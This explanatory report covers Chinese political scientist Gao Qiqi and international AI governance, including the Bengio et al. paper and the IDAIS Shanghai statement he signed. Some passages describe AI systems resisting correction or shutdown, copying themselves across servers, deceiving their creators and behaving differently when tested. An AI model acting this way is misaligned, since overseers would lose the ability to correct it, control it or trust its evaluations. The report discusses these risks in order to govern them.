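# Gao Qiqi on international AI safety cooperation and global AI governance

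## Who Gao Qiqi is, and the debate Gao entered

Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) is a Chinese political scientist and professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Gao writes about global AI governance, meaning the rules, bodies and agreements that states and others use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Most of this writing is in Chinese, and there is little public material in English. Gao Qiqi is not Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who has also written about the dangers of advanced AI.

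### Posts and research

Before Fudan, Gao worked at East China University of Political Science and Law, also in Shanghai. According to an undated author biography from the Dutch bookseller Donner, Gao directed two institutes there, one for political science and one for an "Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Index". The biography also lists two indexes that Gao planned, the State Participation Index in Global Governance and the National Governance Index. Their names suggest Gao was already interested in comparing how states govern themselves and how much they participate in global governance. Gao was also vice-chair of a committee on cyberspace security strategy and law, and of the Shanghai American Society.

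The year Gao moved to Fudan is unclear. Gao was still at the law university in June 2019. By September 2025, Fudan's website listed Gao as a professor of international politics in its School of International Relations and Public Affairs. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, gives the same affiliation in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

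Fudan's pages name three of Gao's research projects. The earliest with a known date ran from February 2015 to July 2018 and dealt with the rule of law and the modernisation of state governance. Fudan University's *全面推进依法治国与国家治理现代化研究* (2025) records it as a key project of the National Social Science Fund, China's main state funder of social science. The same fund supported a larger project, from August 2018 to September 2020, on the political safeguards China needs to digitise its economy and government. Fudan University's *加快数字化发展与建设数字中国的政治保障研究* (2025) lists that project next to one on "actively participating in the reform and construction of global governance". This last title is the closest match to Gao's later work on AI, and its wording follows a stock phrase of Chinese official policy. The titles show only what Gao set out to study, not what Gao concluded.

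### Why a political scientist takes up AI safety

Much of AI safety is engineering. Researchers try to make systems do what their designers intend, test them for dangerous abilities, and keep people able to correct or stop them. Even if engineers had a reliable safety test, somebody would still have to decide which systems must pass it, who checks the results, and what happens when a government refuses to let inspectors in. A rival government would also need a reason to believe the results. These are questions about power and trust between states, which scholars of international politics study.

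Gao's training therefore affects how much weight to give different claims. A political scientist mostly relies on computer scientists to judge whether an AI system could escape human control, but has relevant expertise on whether states could agree to prevent it and keep to the agreement.

The risks at issue here are catastrophe and human extinction, which could result from people misusing advanced AI or losing control of it, meaning that they can no longer correct or stop it. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which many leading AI scientists signed, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Scientists still disagree about how likely such outcomes are. Some policy specialists also think the subject distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased sentencing algorithms.

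The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, explained in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that it can refer to catastrophic accidents, cybersecurity, or the control of politically sensitive content. Sheehan also noted that Chinese leaders had long spoken of keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" in contexts that pointed to national security. So when a Chinese scholar calls for AI *anquan*, the reader has to work out the meaning from the surrounding text.

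### The seat on the national committee

In March 2019 China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on the governance of "new-generation" AI, chaired by Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xue said its job was to research policy recommendations and identify areas for international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the committee's principles with a short introduction, lists seven members, including Gao, though the biography from Donner gives the number as eight. Two of the seven came from companies and the rest from universities and research institutes.

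Several of Gao's fellow members later became prominent voices on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, then at the online retailer JD.com, went on to lead the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, and in July 2024 argued that AI research urgently needed to be rebalanced toward safety. Xue Lan and another member, Zeng Yi, spoke in Washington in spring 2026 at an event that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. Tsinghua University's I-AIIG reported that they and two scholars from North American universities warned there that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome and no longer science fiction. Gao's early membership alongside them doesn't by itself show whether Gao shared their concerns.

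The committee published eight principles in June 2019. Most dealt with familiar matters such as fairness, privacy and shared responsibility, but three bear on Gao's later subject. Under "secure/safe and controllable", the committee wanted AI systems to become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy over time. Under "open collaboration", it favoured international dialogue and a broad consensus on rules, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". Under "agile governance", which means adjusting rules as the technology changes, it asked for continued research into the risks of increasingly advanced AI.

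In September 2021 the committee also issued a set of ethical norms, which included a call to keep AI always under human control. Sheehan regards this as the first hint that concerns about the most advanced systems had reached Chinese policy. But the norms were non-binding guidance from a single ministry, and they did not necessarily represent the views of the Communist Party leadership.

A seat on such a committee probably gives its holder some influence. Academics tend to fill government advisory bodies in China, and Sheehan thinks that senior scientists and scholars there often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts, while company executives have a weaker one. The seat shows that the ministry thought Gao worth consulting, but not that it took Gao's advice, or that Gao wrote or even agreed with any particular principle. The committee issued the principles as a group,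 and outsiders contributed too. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, for example, reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting.

Some advisory bodies also do little in public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied a different committee from Gao's in *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. That committee advises on developing the AI industry, and CSET found Chinese press reports of only one event that the full committee attended after its opening meeting in November 2017. Gao's committee has been more visible, and Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* still described Xue as its chair in 2026. It is unclear whether Gao is still a member.

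A better-documented case of Chinese experts shaping policy on extreme AI risk followed the first international AI safety summit in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that a group of experts with strong foreign connections created a Chinese body that could discuss the risks of the most advanced AI with other countries. They designed it to fit China's domestic politics, in which AI safety had become a legitimate priority but still ranked below economic growth. Creating such a body is much stronger evidence of influence than appearing on a membership list.

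### Who should make the rules

Governments and scholars disagree about where countries should settle rules for AI. One view, the UN-centred approach, is that they should do so mainly at the United Nations, where every state has a seat. Its appeal is legitimacy, since AI built in a few countries will affect all the others, and people have less reason to follow a rule they had no say in. The obvious worry is that the UN would be slow, because its 193 member states have very different interests and most have no advanced AI companies to regulate.

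A smaller group of leading states could move faster, and it would include the governments with authority over the major developers. The November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom came close to this model. China and 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, but it imposed no new requirements. Countries that fear being left out of such a group also have good reason to distrust it.

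Another option is unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call Track II, where scholars and experts from different countries talk without speaking for their governments. IDAIS is the main example in AI safety. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell initiated the first dialogue in October 2023, and four more had followed by 2026, in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced a list of recommended red lines, things that no AI system must ever do or be allowed to do. Scientists can speak more freely than diplomats and can agree on the dangers before their governments do, but they cannot bind states or companies.

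China has, to some degree, supported all of these at once. Its government signed the Bletchley Declaration while arguing for the UN, and its scientists have attended IDAIS from the start. Attending an unofficial dialogue is therefore weak evidence of where a scholar thinks binding rules should come from.

China's preference for the UN is partly defensive. Chinese officials have repeatedly said that they fear being cut out of international arrangements, and Sheehan suggests that this fear was one reason China signed the Bletchley Declaration, whatever its leaders thought of the risks. Other countries can't leave China out at the UN, where it has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council.

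The same arithmetic partly explains the emphasis on developing countries. The Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) makes up most of the UN's membership. Chinese writers make the case in terms of fairness. A law scholar at Tongji University argued in 上观新闻's *人工智能的四个“时代之问”，中国如何作答* (2026) that global rules are fragmented, that countries of the Global South struggle to take part on equal terms, and that existing governance increasingly exports a single set of values. The article presents the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, as part of the remedy, along with training and practical help so that poorer countries can use AI models and train them on their own data. Fairness and self-interest can both be real motives, since poorer countries do lack computing power and trained staff, and China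 gains allies and customers by offering to help.

### Rivalry with the United States

The case for cooperation between China and the United States is that an AI system that escaped control would threaten people in both countries, wherever it was built. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, therefore proposed joint risk assessments, coordination against malicious users of AI, and more academic collaboration.

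But the same technology also promises economic and military advantage. The more powerful a government expects AI to become, the more it has to fear from an accident and to gain from developing it first. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which makes falling behind itself a danger. Each side also has grounds to suspect that the other's safety proposals are a way to slow it down. An essay from Tsinghua University's CISS, a centre for security and strategy, describes the resulting pattern, in which experts meet, identify common risks and sign declarations, and then their countries go straight back to competing.

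Sheehan considers binding international agreements on the most advanced AI unlikely, but sees room for narrow technical work. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, because fewer Soviet accidents made the United States safer too. AI has no equivalent technology yet, and sharing one would face serious political and strategic obstacles. A commentary from Tsinghua University's CISS places more of the responsibility on Washington, arguing that the United States leaves less room for cooperation when it treats China only as a rival. American critics could reply that China also prioritizes catching up.

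### China's official position: the 2023 Initiative

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules on AI. It is the official position to compare with Gao's own words. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, contains eleven proposals under a general commitment to give development and security equal weight.

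The Chinese government supports testing and assessing AI by level of risk and treating each level differently. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and should ensure that AI always stays under human control. It also calls on countries to work together to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and on all states, "especially major countries", to be cautious about military uses.

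Other proposals are about sovereignty and access. Companies that offer AI products abroad should obey local law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. Every state, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. The government opposes forming exclusive groups along ideological lines and using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to cut supply chains. The text does not name the United States, but by then Washington had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China for a year.

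The last proposal deals with institutions. China wants developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice, along with international aid to close the gap in AI capabilities. It also supports discussing, within the UN framework, the creation of an international body to coordinate AI development, security and governance. This language is fairly cautious, since supporting a discussion is a smaller commitment than proposing an institution, and the text does not specify what powers the body would have. The text also contains no red lines, enforcement method or mention of human extinction.

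Parts of the Initiative closely follow the 2019 principles from Gao's committee. Both use the same four adjectives (auditable, supervisable, traceable, trustworthy), and both include agile governance and respect for national differences in the search for consensus. The 2023 Initiative also mentions the UN and developing countries and contains complaints about exclusive groups and supply chains, none of which appear in the 2019 principles. These parts are more diplomatic, so they are more useful for comparison with Gao. If Gao argued for a UN role or for the Global South before October 2023, the Initiative cannot have been the source of those arguments.

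## Gao's writings on global AI governance, 2017 to mid-2025

The fullest evidence of Gao's views on AI risk before July 2025 is a paper Gao signed with 24 others. A search found no statements by Gao alone from these years on the UN, the Global South or great-power rivalry.

While at East China University of Political Science and Law, Gao published a book on AI governance and the blockchain revolution (人工智能治理与区块链革命). Donner also lists Zhang Jiteng, a research fellow at the university's Institute of Political Science, for the book. A blockchain is a record that many computers hold at once, so that no single party can easily alter it. That could be useful to parties who distrust each other, but it is unclear whether Gao wanted states to use it this way. Gao also joined a panel on international AI governance. According to Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, its chair was Zhang Linghan, a law professor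 and member of the UN's high-level advisory group on AI, so Gao had at least some contact with people advising the UN.

### The joint paper on extreme risks

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that companies were racing to build AI systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, while safety research and regulation fell behind. The paper first appeared in October 2023, the same month as China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Most of the authors are computer scientists, but they also include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

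Four of the 25 authors worked at Chinese institutions, three of them at Tsinghua. One of the three, Xue Lan, chaired the national committee on which Gao sat, which may be how Gao became involved. The paper lists Gao at East China University, so Gao probably moved to Fudan later.

It is reasonable to conclude that Gao publicly supported the warning and the main recommendations, because the authors call it a "consensus paper" and people who sign one normally accept its main claims. But Gao's name is seventeenth on the list, so it would be a mistake to attribute any particular sentence to Gao or to assume that Gao came up with the warning or the recommendations.

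The paper also connects Gao to IDAIS well before Gao signed that group's Shanghai statement in July 2025. All four scientists who initiated the first IDAIS meeting were co-authors. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the statement from that meeting, which calls for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Bengio and colleagues ask the same of major technology companies and public funders. Because the two groups overlapped so much, the shared demand is not evidence that they reached the same conclusion independently.

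### How people could lose control

Bengio and colleagues were concerned partly about the speed of AI development. They reported that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling each year, while AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient each year. Together, these figures imply that the effective computing power used to train the leading models was growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, a rule that took governments three years to negotiate would apply to models trained with roughly a thousand times the effective computing power of those that existed when negotiations began. Meanwhile, only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

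Loss of control starts with a fairly ordinary engineering problem. Developers train an AI system by rewarding it for certain results, but the reward usually captures only part of what they want, so the system may learn to meet the literal target and miss its purpose. Training data also can't cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue the wrong goal in a new one. When a system only answers questions, a person can often catch the mistake before acting on it. That is harder with autonomous systems, which pursue goals and act on their own.

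A capable system with the wrong goal could also have a reason to avoid correction, because people who noticed the problem would try to change it or shut it down. The authors suggest that such a system could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do. AI already helps write much of the world's software, and a future system could insert security flaws and exploit them later. This becomes an international problem because a government can order a company on its own territory to switch off a system but has no such authority over copies running abroad.

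People could also hand over control voluntarily. If AI systems are faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that pays people to check every AI decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Governments and militaries could face the same pressure. Each might prefer that everyone keep the human checks, but be unwilling to keep them if others don't. This argument depends more on how rivals behave under pressure than on predictions about how machines will behave, so it is the part of the paper closest to Gao's own field.

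Bengio and colleagues say that the worst case could be the "marginalization or extinction of humanity", but they do not estimate how likely this is. When the paper appeared, software that satisfied only the letter of its instructions was already a familiar problem, and computer worms had long spread without permission. But an AI system that combined these abilities well enough to defeat human intervention was still a forecast.

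Besides loss of control, the authors want governments to manage the use of AI by criminals and terrorists, automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance. Some critics think that extreme risks distract from present harms such as discrimination. The authors reply that both often have similar causes and solutions. This seems right for some measures, such as outside audits and legal liability, but is less convincing for research budgets, because money spent on preventing a future catastrophe can't be spent on fixing a biased algorithm.

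### What governments would have to do

National governments would carry out most of this plan. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to keep a register of the most advanced systems, monitor the use of supercomputers, require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They also want outside auditors to be able to work on site from the start of a model's development, examine its inner workings and train it further. Further training matters because a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability in testing may show it after a little more training.

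But the authors don't think testing is enough. Tests can sometimes show that a model is dangerous, but they can't reliably show that it is safe, and an advanced system might behave differently when it is being evaluated. They therefore want the burden of proof to fall on developers, who would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their system would stay within acceptable limits and not cross certain red lines. Companies already do this in aviation and for medical devices. Governments would set the limits and have independent experts check the argument.

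A safety case also depends on evidence, and the authors admit that much of the necessary science does not exist yet. An honest developer of a very capable system might be unable to make the case at all, so the rule would work as a ban until the science improved. The authors seem to accept this, since they say governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their use in important social roles and halt development if worrying abilities appear.

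They also propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability and relax if progress slows. This is meant to be acceptable to people who disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive. It could also help in diplomacy, since a government that expects slow progress would give up little by signing. But countries would need to agree on how to measure those levels, and a state with a leading developer would have an incentive to deny that its systems had reached them.

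Until such rules exist, the authors want companies to publish "if-then" commitments that state what they will do if they find specific dangerous abilities in their models. Regulators could then use the best of these as a basis for standards that apply to everyone.

### The UN, or a smaller group?

The international part of the plan is much less developed. Bengio and colleagues call for international governance to enforce standards and want national regulators to be able to help arrange agreements and partnerships with other countries. They do not give the UN a role or propose a new international organisation, so Gao's signature is equally compatible with a UN-centred approach and with an agreement among a few leading states.

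The plan calls for the closest scrutiny of the few most powerful systems, which developers train on billion-dollar supercomputers. This suggests that a small group of governments enforcing similar rules could cover most of the danger.

But a small group's lack of legitimacy could become a practical problem. An excluded country might decline to enforce the group's rules when a developer moves there, or when the country can build advanced systems itself. The group might work well for a few years and then lose influence as the technology spreads.

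Who is in the group also matters. Wasil and Durgin describe a 2024 American bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, that would have directed officials to seek coalitions with "like-minded countries" on AI standards. They also note that the United States, the United Kingdom and others had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, which did not include China at the time. Such a group might agree more easily because its members already trust each other, but it would leave out one of the two leading AI powers, and so a large share of the systems that most need checking.

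Automatic thresholds would help a body open to all states act faster, because states could negotiate the rules in advance instead of reaching a new agreement each time the technology improved. They would not solve the problem of enforcement. A national regulator can fine a company or stop its work, but no international body could easily do the same to China or the United States.

Inspection would be hard in either kind of body. The paper calls for outside auditors to have deep access to advanced systems, and for security strong enough to keep out hackers working for foreign states. These aims are reasonably compatible within one country, but they conflict between rivals, because a foreign inspector who can verify a system's safety may also learn how to copy it. The paper does not resolve this conflict or the choice between an inclusive body and a small one.

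### Rivalry and developing countries

Bengio and colleagues treat dangerous competition as something rules can change. They say companies, militaries and governments cut corners because doing so gives them an advantage, while society bears much of the harm. Strict assessments and legal liability would make careless development less attractive. They hope regulators can encourage a "race to the top" among companies, in which the most careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

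This view is more hopeful than one in which great powers must always compete for every advantage. But the argument is mainly about companies under a common regulator, so it would be going too far to read the paper as Gao's theory of relations between China and the United States. The paper mentions the two countries together only as "key players" that, like the EU and the UK, have joined discussions and introduced early rules. It doesn't discuss American controls on chip exports, or why either government should believe the other's safety reports.

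It says even less about what richer countries owe the Global South. The paper warns that AI could deepen global inequalities, especially if a few powerful actors control it, and says its benefits should be distributed fairly. It also calls for research on building the values of many different populations into AI systems. But it proposes no programme for sharing computing power, training people or giving poorer countries more influence over the rules.

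The plan would probably affect developing countries unevenly. Few of them have developers who would face its strictest requirements, and the plan is meant to protect low-risk uses and academic research from unnecessary bureaucracy. Companies and universities in poorer countries could therefore carry on with most of their work. However, tight controls on the most capable systems might keep those countries from using them, which would widen the gap in capabilities that the Chinese government says it wants to close.

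### Comparison with the official position

The joint paper by Bengio and colleagues and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's 2023 Initiative both support human control, closer scrutiny of riskier systems and action against terrorist misuse. Both also present AI as a source of great benefits. Those in the Initiative include help with climate change and biodiversity loss, and Bengio and colleagues hope that AI will protect ecosystems and cure diseases.

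But the position Gao co-signed is much more demanding. The Initiative refers to risks that are hard to foresee, while Bengio and colleagues describe how one of those risks could end in extinction. They also want governments to be prepared to halt the development of certain systems, which is hard to reconcile with the party's statement that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The Initiative calls for caution on military AI, but Bengio and colleagues go further and call the exclusion of military systems a weakness of existing rules.

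The two documents also differ on openness. Wasil and Durgin quote a passage of the Initiative that calls for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology publicly available "under open-source terms". Anyone can download and modify an open model, and its developer cannot take it back. For exceptionally capable systems, the joint paper says governments must be ready to require access controls and strong protection against theft. One could support both positions by sharing weaker models and restricting the strongest, but somebody would have to decide which models to restrict, and that decision would matter greatly to developing countries.

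Other Chinese scholars also endorsed warnings of this kind. Wasil and Durgin quote computer scientists at Peking University who thought that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. They also quote Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, who warned in 2020 about AI systems that might harm people to protect themselves. By 2024 a Chinese standards committee was also telling providers of generative AI to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

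Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority. But they looked specifically for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views were. It does suggest that a scholar in Gao's position could support the joint paper without contradicting what other Chinese experts and some official bodies were already saying in public.

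## The Shanghai statement of July 2025 and what followed

In July 2025 Gao signed a second joint warning about extreme AI risk, this time calling for an international body to help enforce limits on AI. The warning came from the fourth IDAIS meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, hosted the meeting with two local research centres, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories, with Gao twentieth. The others include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Gao's committee chair, Xue Lan.

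The scientists then presented the text to senior Chinese officials and to executives of Chinese technology companies.

### Systems that deceive their makers

The signatories were mainly worried about deception. They wrote that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Propensity means that a system tends to do this, even if nobody has asked it to. For example, a model might behave well during testing but differently once it is in use.

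"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the 2024 joint paper, had also raised this possibility, but only for future systems. In Shanghai the scientists cited examples and case studies from existing systems. This is a stronger claim, but a system can try to deceive its makers and do it badly, so the evidence shows more about how AI systems tend to behave than about how close people are to losing control of them.

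The participants in the Beijing dialogue of March 2024 had already recommended a ban on developing AI that deceives its creators. Twelve people signed both the Beijing statement and the Shanghai statement, which said sixteen months later that such deception was starting to appear. That may be why the Shanghai group asked for verifiable red lines.

Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April, raised a similar concern. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a review of the July World AI Conference in Shanghai, reported his warning that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself.

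### What the signatories want

The signatories want developers to be required to demonstrate that their advanced models are safe. This would involve rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. The idea resembles the "safety case" in the 2024 paper. But tests are least reliable for the danger the signatories emphasised, because a deceptive system may also deceive its testers. Monitoring after release helps somewhat, because the system would have to keep up the deception for longer and in many more situations, but by then people would already be relying on it.

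They also want states to agree on "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Verification matters because a government has little reason to trust a promise that no AI system will copy itself without permission if it can't find out whether anyone has broken it. States would need to agree on a test for each red line and then get access to the systems that might cross it. Access is fairly easy for models that anyone can download, but much harder for a model that a company or an army keeps to itself.

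Of the three demands, this one is closest to Gao's field. It also goes further than the 2024 paper, which proposed no new international organisation. But an international body doesn't have to be part of the UN, so Gao's signature still doesn't show support for a UN-centred approach.

Third, the signatories ask for AI that is "safe by design". Developers usually build a capable model and then add safeguards, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, but people often find ways around these. The signatories want developers to build safety in from the start. There is no proven way to do this for the most capable models, so the request is best understood as a call for research that may or may not succeed.

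### What Gao's signature shows

As with the 2024 paper, Gao's signature shows public endorsement of the joint text, but not authorship or agreement with every clause. It also doesn't show that Gao attended the meeting, since attending and signing were separate. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, attended but is not listed as a signatory.

The signatories included a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun and two staff members of CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry. People in such different positions probably had to compromise on the wording, and some may have disliked parts of it.

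Gao is not on the signatory lists of the earlier Oxford, Beijing or Venice dialogues. This is weak evidence that Gao's views changed, since Gao had already signed the 2024 paper and the organisers may not have invited Gao to those dialogues.

### Two later appeals

In September 2025 another group published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether Gao signed it. Governments have almost no chance of meeting that deadline, which is less than four weeks away.

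IDAIS met for a fifth time in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. It is also unclear whether Gao signed the resulting declaration, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives in full. The London signatories focused on misuse and mentioned loss of control mainly as a later danger. They warned that, within a year, people with few resources could gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They expected AI to give more people access to dangerous biology too, though more slowly.

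Their proposals are more specific than the Shanghai ones. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyberattack ability at which a model must undergo testing before release and at which its developer may have to delay the release. A legal agreement would set these levels, because the signatories did not want to rely on voluntary promises alone. They also want compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, so that suppliers can catch attempts to build a dangerous pathogen.

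The London group said that leading AI powers, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility to coordinate. But it asked each to develop its own capacity to test advanced systems, and did not propose foreign inspectors. Rivals would find this much easier to accept than the verification that the Shanghai group had called for, but each government would have to trust the other's results.

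A search found no statement by Gao alone since 22 July 2025 on any part of this debate, including the UN, the Global South and US–China talks. Later events can therefore be compared only with the text Gao signed, not with Gao's own view of them.

### A new organisation and a UN dialogue

China proposed WAICO in the same month as the Shanghai statement. Concordia AI considered the details and timetable vague at the time, but the project then moved fairly quickly. According to CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026), the signing ceremony for the founding agreement took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened.

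Xi Jinping gave the opening speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand among the guests. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, presents WAICO as China's response to calls from the Global South.

The new international organisation for AI, WAICO, doesn't seem to be the one the Shanghai signatories had in mind. They wanted a body that would coordinate verification of red lines, whereas CGTN describes WAICO's purpose much more broadly, as promoting AI development and governance. It is unclear whether WAICO will have any power to inspect AI systems. Even if it did, it would need access to American systems to do the job the signatories described.

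WAICO could still contribute to safety in a more modest way. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports Andrew Yao's view that Shanghai could attract foreign experts and become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance. An organisation based there might help the city do so if its members care about safety as well as access to the technology.

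The UN held its own dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that six months of consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups that took part ranked safety first. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the computing power, skills and institutions to use AI.

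That result is a problem for anyone who hopes the UN will take up the Shanghai proposals, because governments decide what the UN does and, as a group, their priority differed from the scientists'. Their choice is understandable, since most countries have a lot to gain from cheaper access. A UN-centred approach might therefore produce useful programmes for the Global South well before it produces verifiable red lines.

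The United States took part only at the working level. Its representative, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke mostly about adoption and economic growth.

### The US–China talks

The United States and China held the AI talks planned for September 2026. Donald Trump and Xi had agreed on them in Beijing in May, two years after the previous official dialogue on AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" during a round of trade talks in the United States.

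Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, suggested to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The system would cover incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American controls on chip exports.

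China accepted the idea within days. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that the countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next round in November. It is unclear whether that round took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

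These steps go beyond what the two governments had agreed on when Gao signed the Shanghai statement, and the military agreement resembles a red line. But as officials have described them, none of the steps includes verification. Each government would decide for itself which incidents to report. Exchanging test methods does not require either side to show the other its models or results. It would also be very hard to tell from outside whether a person or a machine had ordered an attack.

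### Would rivals accept inspection?

The main objection to the Shanghai plan is that the United States and China will never let each other inspect their best AI systems. The Trump administration has come closest to taking this position, although its public statements focus more on rules and competition than on inspection. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had also been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing America's lead.

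Bessent has argued that this lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. A government that restricts chips this tightly is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine the models that run on its best chips.

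China has sounded more willing. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. But his appeal doesn't commit China to opening its own laboratories.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's centre for security and strategy, argues for limited agreements. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao (2026) accepts that talks cannot end strategic competition but thinks they can help China and the United States manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep their rivalry from causing a crisis.

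Some former American officials also favour talks, for more self-interested reasons. They say that discussing safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

Xiao's argument is strongest for dangers that benefit neither side. Both governments want to keep terrorists from using AI to attack power grids or make pathogens, so each has its own reason to act and needs less proof that the other is doing so. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a government might accept some risk of an accident to develop a powerful system first, and its rival would want much better evidence than a promise.

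So the reply supports measures such as the incident channel, but it doesn't really answer the objection to inspecting each other's most advanced systems. Better technology might answer that objection, because governments would have less reason to refuse inspections if an inspector could confirm that a system had passed a test without learning how to copy it. At the Venice dialogue in 2024, scientists called for more funding for verification research, so that other countries could trust safety claims by developers and states.
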